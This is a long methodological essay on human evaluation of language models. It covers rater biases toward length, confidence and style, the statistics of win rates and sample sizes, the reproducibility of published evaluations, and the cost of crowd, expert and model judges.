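Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish reliability, which is agreement between raters, from validity, which is agreement with a known correct answer. Raters can agree on a wrong answer because they share a false belief. If ten raters all believe that a night in the freezer kills the bacteria in gym shoes, they will rate a response that says so as accurate, and kappa can't detect their mistake. Guidelines can also produce agreement without validity. If researchers told raters always to choose the longer response, the raters would agree almost perfectly, but their choices wouldn't show which response was better.

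In a less extreme case, HREF's raters agreed 71.0 percent of the time on fact checking, well above the average, although nobody had required them to know the subject or shown them the experts' answers. They may have looked things up, or they may have trusted the same confident response. A program that picked whichever response was more similar to the expert's answer matched the raters 71.5 percent of the time, which is some evidence that they weren't simply fooled. But similar wording doesn't guarantee that the facts are right, so an expert would have to check some of the pairs, including some on which the raters agreed, because any mistake they all shared would be among those.

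## What raters reward besides quality

Shared tastes, like shared false beliefs, can lead raters to agree on a wrong answer. Most people sincerely prefer answers that are detailed, confident and free of grammatical mistakes. But a wrong answer can have all of these qualities, and a rater who doesn't notice the error may well choose it.

### Answers with planted flaws

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much different flaws cost an answer by planting them on purpose. They took 40 of Vicuna's 80 questions, leaving out math, coding, estimation, role-play and creative writing so that anyone could judge the answers. GPT-4 then wrote twelve answers to each question. Six had about 100 words each:

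- a correct answer
- one with a minor factual error
- one with about three minor factual errors
- one with about three major factual errors
- one with the occasional spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English
- one with the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner

The other six followed the same pattern in about 50 words. GPT-4 didn't always make the mistakes the researchers asked for, so they checked every answer by hand and edited some.

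One question is about effective ways to deal with stress. The answer with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen. The one with major errors gives advice that a rater could doubt without medical training: ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The 377 crowd workers came from Mechanical Turk, lived in the United States and had excellent records on the platform. They made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of answers to each question in both orders. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty expert raters judged a sample of 200 comparisons after two training sessions. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not necessarily any knowledge of the subject. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 served as LLM judges.

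The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. The table shows how many points each flaw cost, compared with the correct 100-word answer.

| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
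| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

Crowd workers penalized major factual errors less than bad grammar, and much less than brevity. The 66-point gap between the correct answer and the one with major errors means the correct answer would win only about 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win. The long answer with major errors would beat the short correct one 58 percent of the time.

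The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study rated factual errors more favorably than brevity or poor grammar. Wu and Aji conclude the same of judges in general, but the experts penalized major errors twice as heavily as brevity and five times as heavily as bad grammar. The experts would prefer the correct answer to the one with major errors 83 percent of the time. Their ratings are rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The LLM judges also penalized major errors heavily, but bad grammar even more.

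It's reasonable for a short answer to lose some comparisons, since someone who asks how to deal with stress may want more than two suggestions. Bad grammar is also a real fault. But it's worrying that the crowd workers penalized plainly wrong advice so little.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji suggest rating accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, much as *HELM Instruct* used a separate question for each of its five criteria. This improved GPT-4's ratings considerably. When it judged only accuracy, a correct answer lost 42 points for being short instead of 386, while several major errors still lowered the score by 406. But this required a separate prompt for each criterion. With one prompt for all three, GPT-4 rated a long answer with a minor factual error as more accurate than a short correct one.

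Even when crowd workers rated accuracy separately, they still took off more points for brevity (93) than for several major errors (26), although shortening a correct answer doesn't make it less accurate. Experts took off 217 points for major errors, but also 140 for brevity.

The raters answered all three questions on the same screen, so their general impression of an answer may have influenced every rating. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar effect. As an attention check, they showed crowd workers some responses that belonged to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request.

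Researchers could avoid this by giving each criterion to different raters, but rating three criteria would then take three times as many readings of each response. Asking about errors before asking for an overall score is cheaper. When Hosking and colleagues did this, nearly every type of error was more strongly related to the overall score than it was among raters who gave only that score. Asking about errors first makes raters give more weight to the errors they find, but it doesn't help them find errors.

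### Confident errors

In early 2023, several research groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained similar models, with up to 13 billion parameters, for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), and at first got the same impression. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 percent of the models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

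The researchers then tested the models on questions with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's general conversations and 15 afterward. ChatGPT scored 31. Tests of coding and general knowledge also showed little or no improvement.

The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before the training, the model used a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterward in 81 percent. GPT-4 classified 57 percent of the responses as authoritative in tone before the training and 98 percent afterward. In one example, a model's explanation of the difference between two machine-learning methods had an overview, a list and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but was completely wrong.

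The 70 percent includes ties, which makes a weaker model look better. The tests also used different questions from the ones the raters saw, so we can't tell how many responses the raters misjudged. Still, the results are a good reason to run a factual test alongside any human evaluation. A program can score short factual answers at almost no cost, and a model that raters like but that does badly on the test needs a closer look.

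Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence more directly. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, and had crowd workers check the responses for seven kinds of error. The three researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

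| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative responses, while the crowd workers found the fewest in them. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction and knew what effect they were looking for, but those problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 2 and 25 percent.

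The crowd workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error. Few people could check many facts in that time. The researchers' own checks found nearly five times as many errors in ordinary responses as the crowd workers did, which suggests that careful checking helps, although it doesn't show how much extra time a crowd worker would need. Researchers who want raters to look things up should pay by the hour and ask for a source for each disputed claim.

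Majority votes can make the problem worse. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined four judgments of each response by taking the most common answer. If three people overlook a false statement and one finds it, this method records no error. When any rater reports a factual error and gives a source, following up the report makes more sense than taking a vote.

### Length

Raters often prefer longer responses. In the experiment with planted flaws, the longer answer won 57 percent of the time with crowd workers, 52 percent with experts and 68 percent with GPT-4. But this doesn't prove that raters liked length itself. In a case from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, but those answers also covered more of what the judges were looking for. Models that wrote more than twice as much on average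 scored no higher overall.

A better check is to change the length of a response and see whether raters change their minds. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 51 practicing lawyers and a much more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model answered 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make its analysis excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the response written to the higher standard 66.9 percent of the time, but that response was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs.

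Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again. The excellent response stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. For example, a 1,000-word weaker response paired with a 2,000-word excellent one would grow to about 3,000 words. The excellent responses' win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, the win rate at equal length would be 57 percent, halfway between these figures. About two thirds of the excellent responses' original advantage over 50 percent would then be associated with length, with an uncertainty range of roughly 40 to 95 percent. This may not all be bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, as Yang and colleagues point out.

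Lawyers also scored responses against detailed lists of criteria written by legal experts. Their scores matched the intended order of the responses only 54.2 percent of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long as comparing responses. The low match rate may not mean that separate criteria work poorly, because the intended order was almost the same as the order by length. A method that ignored length could do badly on this test even if it judged the legal work well.

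Most researchers can't rewrite every response, but they can adjust for length statistically. Suppose raters compare models A and B on 400 instructions. A's response is longer in 300 pairs, and A wins 210 of them, or 70 percent. B's response is longer in the other 100, and A wins 50. A's overall win rate is 65 percent, but it would have been 60 percent if each model had written the longer response half the time.

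To account for the size of the difference, researchers can add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = e^(θ_A + βd) / (e^(θ_A + βd) + e^θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the models' strengths, d is how much longer A's response is than B's, and β is the effect of length, estimated from the votes. Setting d to zero gives the expected win rate for responses of equal length.

The adjustment can also remove real quality. If A writes more because it answers every part of a request, the formula treats some of that completeness as bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict human preferences, cites evidence that corrections for length often go too far and make these models perform worse. Length may not matter much anyway. In the human choices that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the preferred responses were only slightly longer, and length,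 emotional tone and politeness each had little influence on their own. Researchers should publish both the original and the adjusted win rate, especially if the adjustment changes the winner.

### Layout and flattery

Headings, lists and emojis may also win votes. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that visitors may favor responses that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, even when the information is about equally good. We can't tell from the imitation models how much layout matters, because their lists, length and tone all changed together.

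To measure how layout affects ratings, researchers can show some raters a response with its original layout and others the same words as plain paragraphs. If the win rate changes, they can show everyone the plain version. This would be unfair to a model that uses a numbered list for a recipe, because the list makes the answer easier to use. Responses to such requests may need to keep their original layout.

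*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people prefer responses that agree with the user. Flattery is harder to study with hired raters because they read flattery addressed to someone else, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena are the users themselves. That probably weakens its effect on hired raters, though those who share the user's opinion may still like a response that agrees with it.

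Researchers can check whether raters favor responses that agree with the user by writing two versions of the same request. In one, the user is sure that a night in the freezer kills the bacteria in gym shoes, and in the other, the user doubts it. If raters choose the response that agrees with the user both times, they are rewarding agreement rather than accuracy. Giving raters the correct answer before they compare the responses should help, but researchers still need to test how much it helps hired raters.

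### When the raters know the subject

Expert raters' choices also depend on more than accuracy, even though experts are the most obvious people to catch errors that others miss. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who judged responses from 13 models without knowing which model wrote each one. The clinicians also scored responses from −2 to 2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, so the researchers could compare clinicians' choices with the scores those same clinicians gave.

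In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians chose the response they had scored lower on accuracy in only 2.1 percent of cases, and the one they had scored lower on harmlessness in only 4.0 percent. But the chosen response scored no higher than the other on accuracy in 39 percent of cases and on harmlessness in 46 percent.

Elhassan and colleagues take this as evidence that preference is a poor guide to clinical safety, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because most of these cases were ties. When two responses are equally safe, a clinician has to choose between them for some other reason. The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first three surface features, but an incomplete answer to a medical question can be dangerous.

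The failure rates are more useful. The model with the highest preference score, GPT-OSS 120B, received a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This doesn't prove that Gemini is safer, because the models faced different mixes of questions. But a hospital would want to know both failure rates, which a win rate doesn't show.

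The researchers also tried correcting the ranking by reversing a vote whenever the clinician had scored the rejected response higher for accuracy or harmlessness. This changed the order of the models, but that alone doesn't show the new order is better. The correction also can't catch errors the clinician missed, because the scores and the vote come from the same person. Having a second clinician check a sample of the preferred responses would catch some of those errors.

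### When style is what the user wants

All of these corrections risk removing something users value. A clear, well-organized answer is easier to use, and people who ask for help may well want the extra detail. Even confidence can be a fair sign of quality, if models sound surer when their answers are better. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and how highly raters scored it, but they couldn't tell which caused which. The *compar:IA* team also finds it difficult to separate the influence of style from users' genuine preferences.

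This is a good reason not to penalize every long or confident response, but it doesn't justify rewarding errors that raters haven't noticed. Researchers can check whether a preference depends on an unnoticed error by telling raters what they missed and asking them to choose again. A rater who likes the seven-step answer about gym shoes for its thoroughness will probably still like it after hearing that it is longer, but one who chose it for the freezer tip may change their mind on learning that freezing doesn't reliably kill the bacteria.

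Researchers should give raters a source they can check rather than an argument, because a wrong argument might still persuade them. A control group that chooses again without new information would show how many raters change their minds anyway. If many more raters change their minds after seeing the source than in the control group, the original win rate partly reflected errors that raters had overlooked.

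## How many judgments a comparison needs

Even with raters who caught every error, the win rate would vary somewhat with the set of instructions given to the models. In a small evaluation, this chance variation can be larger than the difference between the models.

### The margin of error of a win rate

Imagine that researchers could compare models A and B on every instruction of the kind they care about, with every suitable rater, and that A would win a share p of these comparisons. In practice they see only n of them. If each comparison counts as 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, with no ties, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed win rate and p:

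standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The observed win rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate about 95 percent of the time. With 170 comparisons between evenly matched models, the standard error is √(0.25 / 170), or 3.8 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 7.5 points in either direction. If model A wins 55 percent of the 170 comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47.5 to 62.5 percent, so model B may be the better one.

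Halving this margin takes four times as many comparisons, or 680, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The 332 instructions in the Tülu study, with one judgment each, give a margin of about 5.4 points.

Counting ties as half a win narrows the margin, because 0.5 is close to the average score. With the earlier example's 90 wins, 70 losses and 40 ties, the margin is 6.2 points, compared with 6.9 if there had been no ties. A's win rate of 55 percent is still within that margin of 50 percent, so it doesn't show which model is better.

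The margin of error accounts only for random variation. If raters favor long responses, ten thousand judgments will measure that preference very precisely, whether or not length is related to quality.

### Choosing the sample size in advance

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference between two systems that really differ, so a power of 0.80 means an 80 percent chance (*Revisiting the Gold Standard*, 2022). A win rate usually counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent, which would happen only 5 percent of the time if the models were equally good.

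To pass this cutoff 80 percent of the time, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The number of comparisons is therefore

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

With 170 comparisons, researchers have about a 75 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 percent, but only a 25 percent chance of detecting one of 55 percent. They need an observed win rate above 57.5 percent to call A the winner. If the true rate is 55 percent, every significant result in A's favor will exaggerate its lead, so researchers who publish only significant results will mislead readers.

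Real judgments show a similar contrast between easy and hard comparisons. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), the researchers collected crowd workers' judgments, one worker per item, until they could tell which model was better. An easy comparison took an average of 11 to 26 judgments, depending on the certainty they required. A harder one took 273 to 385 judgments on one day and 187 to 350 when they repeated it on another. Some attempts at the harder comparison ran out of judgments before reaching a decision.

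Absolute ratings have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined the most common design at EMNLP 2019, a large language-processing conference: three workers and 100 items. With typical variation in the ratings, this design is too small unless the models differ by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but the three weaker models in the Fraunhofer study were within 0.17 points of one another.

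Researchers can save many ratings by having both models respond to the same instructions and analyzing the difference on each one. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the two models' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, because some instructions are hard for both. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points then takes about 196 instructions, compared with 392 if the researchers treated the two sets of ratings as unrelated.

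### More raters or more instructions

Researchers who can afford 600 judgments could get one judgment on each of 600 instructions or three on each of 200. The better choice depends on how much model A's performance varies across instructions (instruction variance) and how much raters disagree about the same pair of responses (rater variance).

With n instructions and k different raters for each, averaging the k votes divides the rater variance by k but doesn't affect the instruction variance. Averaging over the instructions then divides both by n:

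variance of the win rate = (instruction variance + rater variance / k) / n

The total number of judgments is N = n × k, so the same formula becomes (k × instruction variance + rater variance) / N. For a fixed N, raising k can only increase this variance, so one rater per instruction gives the most precise win rate.

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer A on half the instructions and 30 percent prefer it on the other half. A's true win rate is then 55 percent. The win rate in each half is 25 points from that average, so the instruction variance is 0.25², or 0.0625. The rater variance is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.185. The table shows four ways to allocate 600 judgments.

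| Raters per instruction | Instructions | Margin of error | Independent comparisons with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 4.0 points | 600 |
| 3 | 200 | 4.9 points | about 400 |
| 5 | 120 | 5.6 points | about 300 |
| 10 | 60 | 7.2 points | about 180 |

Even with an unlimited number of raters, 60 instructions would leave a margin of 6.3 points. A second rater would add nothing if raters always agreed, and it wouldn't matter how the researchers divided the judgments if raters effectively chose at random on every instruction.

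The last column shows why researchers must not count several judgments on one instruction as independent. With ten raters per instruction, the simple formula applied to all 600 judgments gives a margin of 4.0 points, when the true margin is 7.2. The formula's margin is too small because ten raters who prefer A's recipe for lentil soup provide good evidence about that recipe but very little about A's tax advice.

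To avoid this mistake, researchers can average the votes on each instruction and calculate the standard error from the n averages, dividing their standard deviation by √n. The same mistake occurs in automatic tests when researchers run a model several times on each question. *evalci* (2026), a description of software for comparing test results, cites a finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one. The method comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If the correct standard error is three times the usual one, 900 results give only as much precision as 100 independent ones.

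Judgments by the same person aren't fully independent either. Suppose raters differ in how often they prefer A, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If three people share 600 instructions, with one judgment per instruction, the margin of error is about 12 points. With 16 people, as in HREF, it is about 6, and with 30 it is about 5. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) varied the total number of raters between 3 and 75, keeping 100 documents and three judgments per summary, and found lower power with fewer raters. "One rater per instruction" should therefore mean many raters who each judge a small share of the instructions.

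Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated how much this matters using real ratings of toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. They simulated one model that answered as the raters did and another with 30 percent of its answers changed at random, and scored each by how often it matched the most common human answer. Detecting the difference between the models took 500 judgments if the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 if it accounted for them. The ratio is rough because they tried only a few total numbers of judgments, but one rater per comment worked best in both cases.

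### When extra raters are worth paying for

Extra raters make sense when instructions are expensive, as in InFoBench, where each one took the work of two experts. If the total cost is fixed, the best number of raters per instruction is

k = √((cost of an instruction / cost of a judgment) × (rater variance / instruction variance)).

In the example above, the second ratio is about 3. If a new instruction costs as much as three judgments, three raters per instruction is best, and if it costs as much as twelve, six is best. When researchers can draw instructions almost free from a large existing collection, one rater per instruction is again best.

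Researchers also need a second person to judge some of the comparisons so that they can measure agreement between raters. A sample is enough, such as the roughly 120 comparisons that two people judged in the Tülu study.

The third exception is when each item needs a reliable label, for example to test an LLM judge. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) cites a 2015 study of machine translation, which found that at least 15 crowd ratings per item were needed to match the true scores well. Simpler judgments may need far fewer. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), workers judged images to test explanations of what single units in a neural network respond to. For most budgets, the researchers expected the smallest error with two raters per image, or one if they combined the ratings with a prediction from an image model.

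Many raters per item also help when researchers want to know how opinion divides. When Pandita and colleagues measured how closely each model reproduced the whole spread of human answers, 20 raters per item worked best for toxic comments. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number was 100, the most they tried. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise concludes that the best balance between items and raters depends on the measure. The rule for win rates still holds because a single vote per item can count toward an average, though it takes more votes to show whether people split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

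### What published evaluations do

Hardly anyone seems to plan sample sizes this way. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full for their June 2026 review and used a language model to analyze more than 1,800. In the papers they read themselves, the median sample was 170 items, with a range from 10 to 23,040, and the median number of raters was three. A sample of 170 pairwise comparisons would have the 7.5-point margin of error calculated earlier, but only 22 percent of the papers used pairwise comparison.

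| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper met 7 of 20 reporting criteria. Not every criterion applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to meet 15 or 16, and only five papers met more than 13. They scored leniently, counting any information on a point, however incomplete. These figures are approximate, because the people who read the papers had agreed on only 81 percent of yes/no questions in a final practice round. Mei and colleagues' paper includes a sample paragraph to show how briefly researchers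 can report these details, but it gives that agreement as 73 percent.

Human evaluation declined across all the conferences in the review much as it did at ACL, with the drop coming in 2025.

| Year | Papers on longer texts | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

Three language models sorted the papers by majority vote. People then checked 356 papers that the models had accepted and found that 72 were not about longer texts or had no human evaluation. In a sample of 50 papers that the models had rejected for having no human evaluation, three had one.

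Errors of this size could shift a share by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a 23-point drop unless the models became much worse at sorting the 2025 papers. The number of papers that use human evaluation nearly doubled in two years, but the number of papers on longer texts nearly tripled, and most of the additional papers didn't use it.

### Repeating old evaluations

The best check on an evaluation is to run it again, but this is rarely possible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched for experiments that laboratories could repeat. They started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and removed those with no new human evaluation and those whose evaluation would cost more than $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Of the 116 left, fewer than 5 percent had enough published information to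 repeat the evaluation.

The researchers then wrote to the authors. They got replies about 39 percent of the papers and enough information to continue with 20 of them. Some authors had since left graduate school and no longer had the files. The team chose six experiments and found flaws in five that made them question whether the work was worth repeating. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment selected for repetition. Some of the original researchers had shown raters the wrong responses, excluded participants without a rule set in advance, or published incorrect numbers.

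*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, a second 2023 paper by Belz, Thomson and colleagues, found the same 5 percent figure in a random sample of 20 papers. Five percent of 20 is only one paper, so the exact figure means little, but most evaluations clearly lacked the necessary information. The paper also reviewed earlier attempts to repeat human evaluations, none of which preserved the original ranking of the systems on every criterion tested.

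Later results are more mixed. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, collected 26 evaluations that other laboratories had repeated once or twice. By the researchers' rough cutoffs for how much the scores varied, 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor.

One of the closest matches between original and new scores came from an evaluation of summaries from four sources, with seven raters. Each source's score was the share of times raters chose its summary as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. The original scores were 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18, and the new ones were 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19.

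In another evaluation, two raters checked scientific definitions from three systems for factual errors. The first time, both raters found an error in 16, 33 and 67 percent of the systems' definitions. When the evaluation was repeated, the figures were 57, 51 and 54 percent, so the best system became the worst. With only two raters, one unusually strict or careless person can easily change the result.

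In a third case, four raters compared two summarizers on fewer than 70 items. The original study and one repetition favored the same summarizer, but a second repetition favored the other, with average ranks of 1.46 and 1.49. A gap that small is well within the margin of error for so few items, so chance could easily explain the disagreement.

Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. Five raters originally scored the readability of three sets of questions and answers for children's stories, giving averages of 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08. Five new raters gave the same sets averages of 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. The second group was evidently stricter, but both groups ranked the sets in the same order.

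Evaluations with more raters tended to give more consistent results. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 had good or medium reproducibility. But nobody assigned the number of raters at random, and simpler questions also tended to produce more consistent results. Three evaluations with only three raters also had good reproducibility, and all of them used just three possible scores. Adding raters probably helps, but it won't fix a question that raters find hard to answer.

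### What a report must state

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* includes a checklist for reports on human evaluation, which asks for a power analysis and a significance test as well as details of the raters and the questions. A reader who has to decide whether to believe a comparison needs at least the following:

- where the instructions came from, and how many there were
- the exact question put to the raters, with the guidelines and any worked examples
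- who the raters were, and how the researchers recruited, screened and paid them
- how many different raters took part, how many judged each instruction, and the most judgments any one of them made
- the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and how the win rate treats ties
- the margin of error, calculated so that several judgments on one instruction don't count as independent
- the smallest difference the researchers wanted to detect, and how they chose the sample size
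- how often raters agreed before any discussion, and how the researchers settled disagreements
- which raters or judgments the researchers excluded, and whether they had set the rule beforehand
- where to find the responses as raters saw them and the individual judgments, with anonymous rater numbers

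## What it costs, and why few models are judged by people

When the better of two models wins 55 percent of comparisons, it takes about 780 judgments to tell them apart reliably. Those judgments cost roughly $780 from crowd workers and about $46,000 from professionals who spend an hour on each comparison, and evaluating a third model means paying for more judgments.

### Adding up a budget

When raters score each response separately, the cost is

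cost = models × instructions × judgments per response × (minutes / 60) × hourly wage × (1 + fee) + fixed costs

The fee is what the platform charges on top of wages. The fixed costs include writing the instructions and recruiting and training the raters. Hidden test items also cost money, and larger evaluations need more of them.

For pairwise comparison, the cost depends on the number of pairs rather than the number of models. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, because each can be compared with M − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Qin and colleagues give N² for N systems, which is about double the correct number, though both grow quadratically.

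At the HREF raters' pace and pay, a comparison takes three minutes and costs 80 cents, or a dollar with a 25 percent platform fee. The table applies this price to 780 comparisons per pair and excludes fixed costs. The last two columns are based on experts paid $59 an hour, the rate in Qin and colleagues' cost comparison.

| Models | Pairs | Crowd workers, 3 minutes each | Experts, 3 minutes each | Experts, 1 hour each |
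|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $780 | $2,300 | $46,000 |
| 5 | 10 | $7,800 | $23,000 | $460,000 |
| 10 | 45 | $35,100 | $104,000 | $2.1 million |
| 30 | 435 | $339,300 | $1.0 million | $20 million |

Comparing ten models with a shared reference model, rather than with each other, would take 7,800 crowd comparisons instead of 35,100. But the gap between two models' win rates is less certain than either win rate alone, so detecting a 5-point gap between two of the ten could take up to twice as many comparisons.

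If researchers compare every pair of models using crowd workers, an eleventh model adds 10 pairs and $7,800 to the bill, and a thirty-first adds 30 pairs and $23,400. With absolute ratings, they would pay only to rate the new model's responses and to re-rate some old ones to check for drift.

Researchers may also have to recruit raters again. If 50 candidates take a ten-pair test, as they did for HREF, at the usual dollar per pair, the test costs $500. That adds 64 percent to the cost of comparing two models but only 6 percent to the cost of comparing all pairs of five. Judging several models together is therefore cheaper than adding them one by one as companies release them.

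### Experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 on the same work

Qin and colleagues compared the cost of three ways of filling in InFoBench's checklists. Their three experts, the Mechanical Turk workers and GPT-4 all judged five models' responses to 50 instructions. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged the responses to each instruction, and the researchers took the majority answer to each yes/no question.

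| | Experts | Crowd workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,416 | $187.50 | $19.40 |
| Time | 24 hours | 36 hours | 1 hour |
| Accuracy on yes/no questions | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| Pairs of models with the same result as the experts' | 100% | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Pairs with the opposite winner | 0% | 13.7% | 3.0% |

The experts scored 100 percent because the researchers treated their majority answers as correct. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how often the experts were wrong, and if they made a mistake, a right answer from GPT-4 was marked wrong. Such mistakes are likely, since the instructions covered many subjects and all three experts worked in language processing. They looked up what they didn't know.

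The crowd workers' low price may also reflect low hourly pay. Each worker earned a dollar for judging all five responses to an instruction, and the platform charged another 25 cents. A typical hard instruction involved about 31 yes/no questions across the five responses. The experts averaged almost ten minutes per instruction, though this may include time spent giving scores from 1 to 5. A crowd worker at that pace would have earned $6.25 an hour. At $15 an hour, the same work would have cost $450 including the fee, more than twice what the researchers paid.

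An evaluation of 30 models on all 500 instructions would be 60 times as large, with ten times the instructions and six times the models. At the same rates, it would cost about $85,000 with experts, $11,250 with crowd workers and $1,160 with GPT-4. The three experts would need 1,440 hours in total, or 12 full-time weeks each.

These are 2023 prices, too old to use in a current budget. The GPT-4 figure is the most dated because it assumes 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written, the rates for a version OpenAI has long since replaced. The human figures depend on wages and response length.

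Cost limited the human judgments to 50 of the 500 instructions. Qin and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge six newer models, including Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, on all 500. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.7 percent, Claude 2.1 86.4 percent and Gemini Pro 85.6 percent. Because GPT-4's judgments differ from the experts' on 11 percent of questions, it could easily have put these three in the wrong order, and there are no human judgments of these versions to check the order against.

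### What raters earn

Most papers don't report pay, and those that do can be hard to compare. In *Active Instruction Tuning*, Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023) used the 252 instructions from *Self-Instruct* to test ways of choosing training data. They paid Mechanical Turk workers 10 cents per comparison and expected this to come to $15 an hour. To earn that much, a worker would have to read the instruction, the reference answer and two responses in 24 seconds. HREF's raters took more than seven times as long, although the responses they read were probably longer.

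Kung and colleagues had three workers judge each pair of responses and repeated the comparison at five stages of training, for a total of 3,780 judgments. At 10 cents each, the judgments come to $378, but the total cost was about $600. Platform fees and the qualification test may explain much of the difference. At a dollar each, the judgments would have cost $3,780. Even at the lower rate, the researchers could not afford to repeat the human evaluation for every method, so people judged only one of the four alternatives to random selection. GPT-4 judged all four for about $50.

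Training can also be a large part of the cost of expert raters. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether five models encourage people in counseling conversations to think for themselves or instead do the thinking for them. Three clinical experts wrote the coding manual, and graduate students in clinical fields judged the responses.

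| Work | Hours | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the manual and setting the expert standard | 40 | $2,500 | $62.50 |
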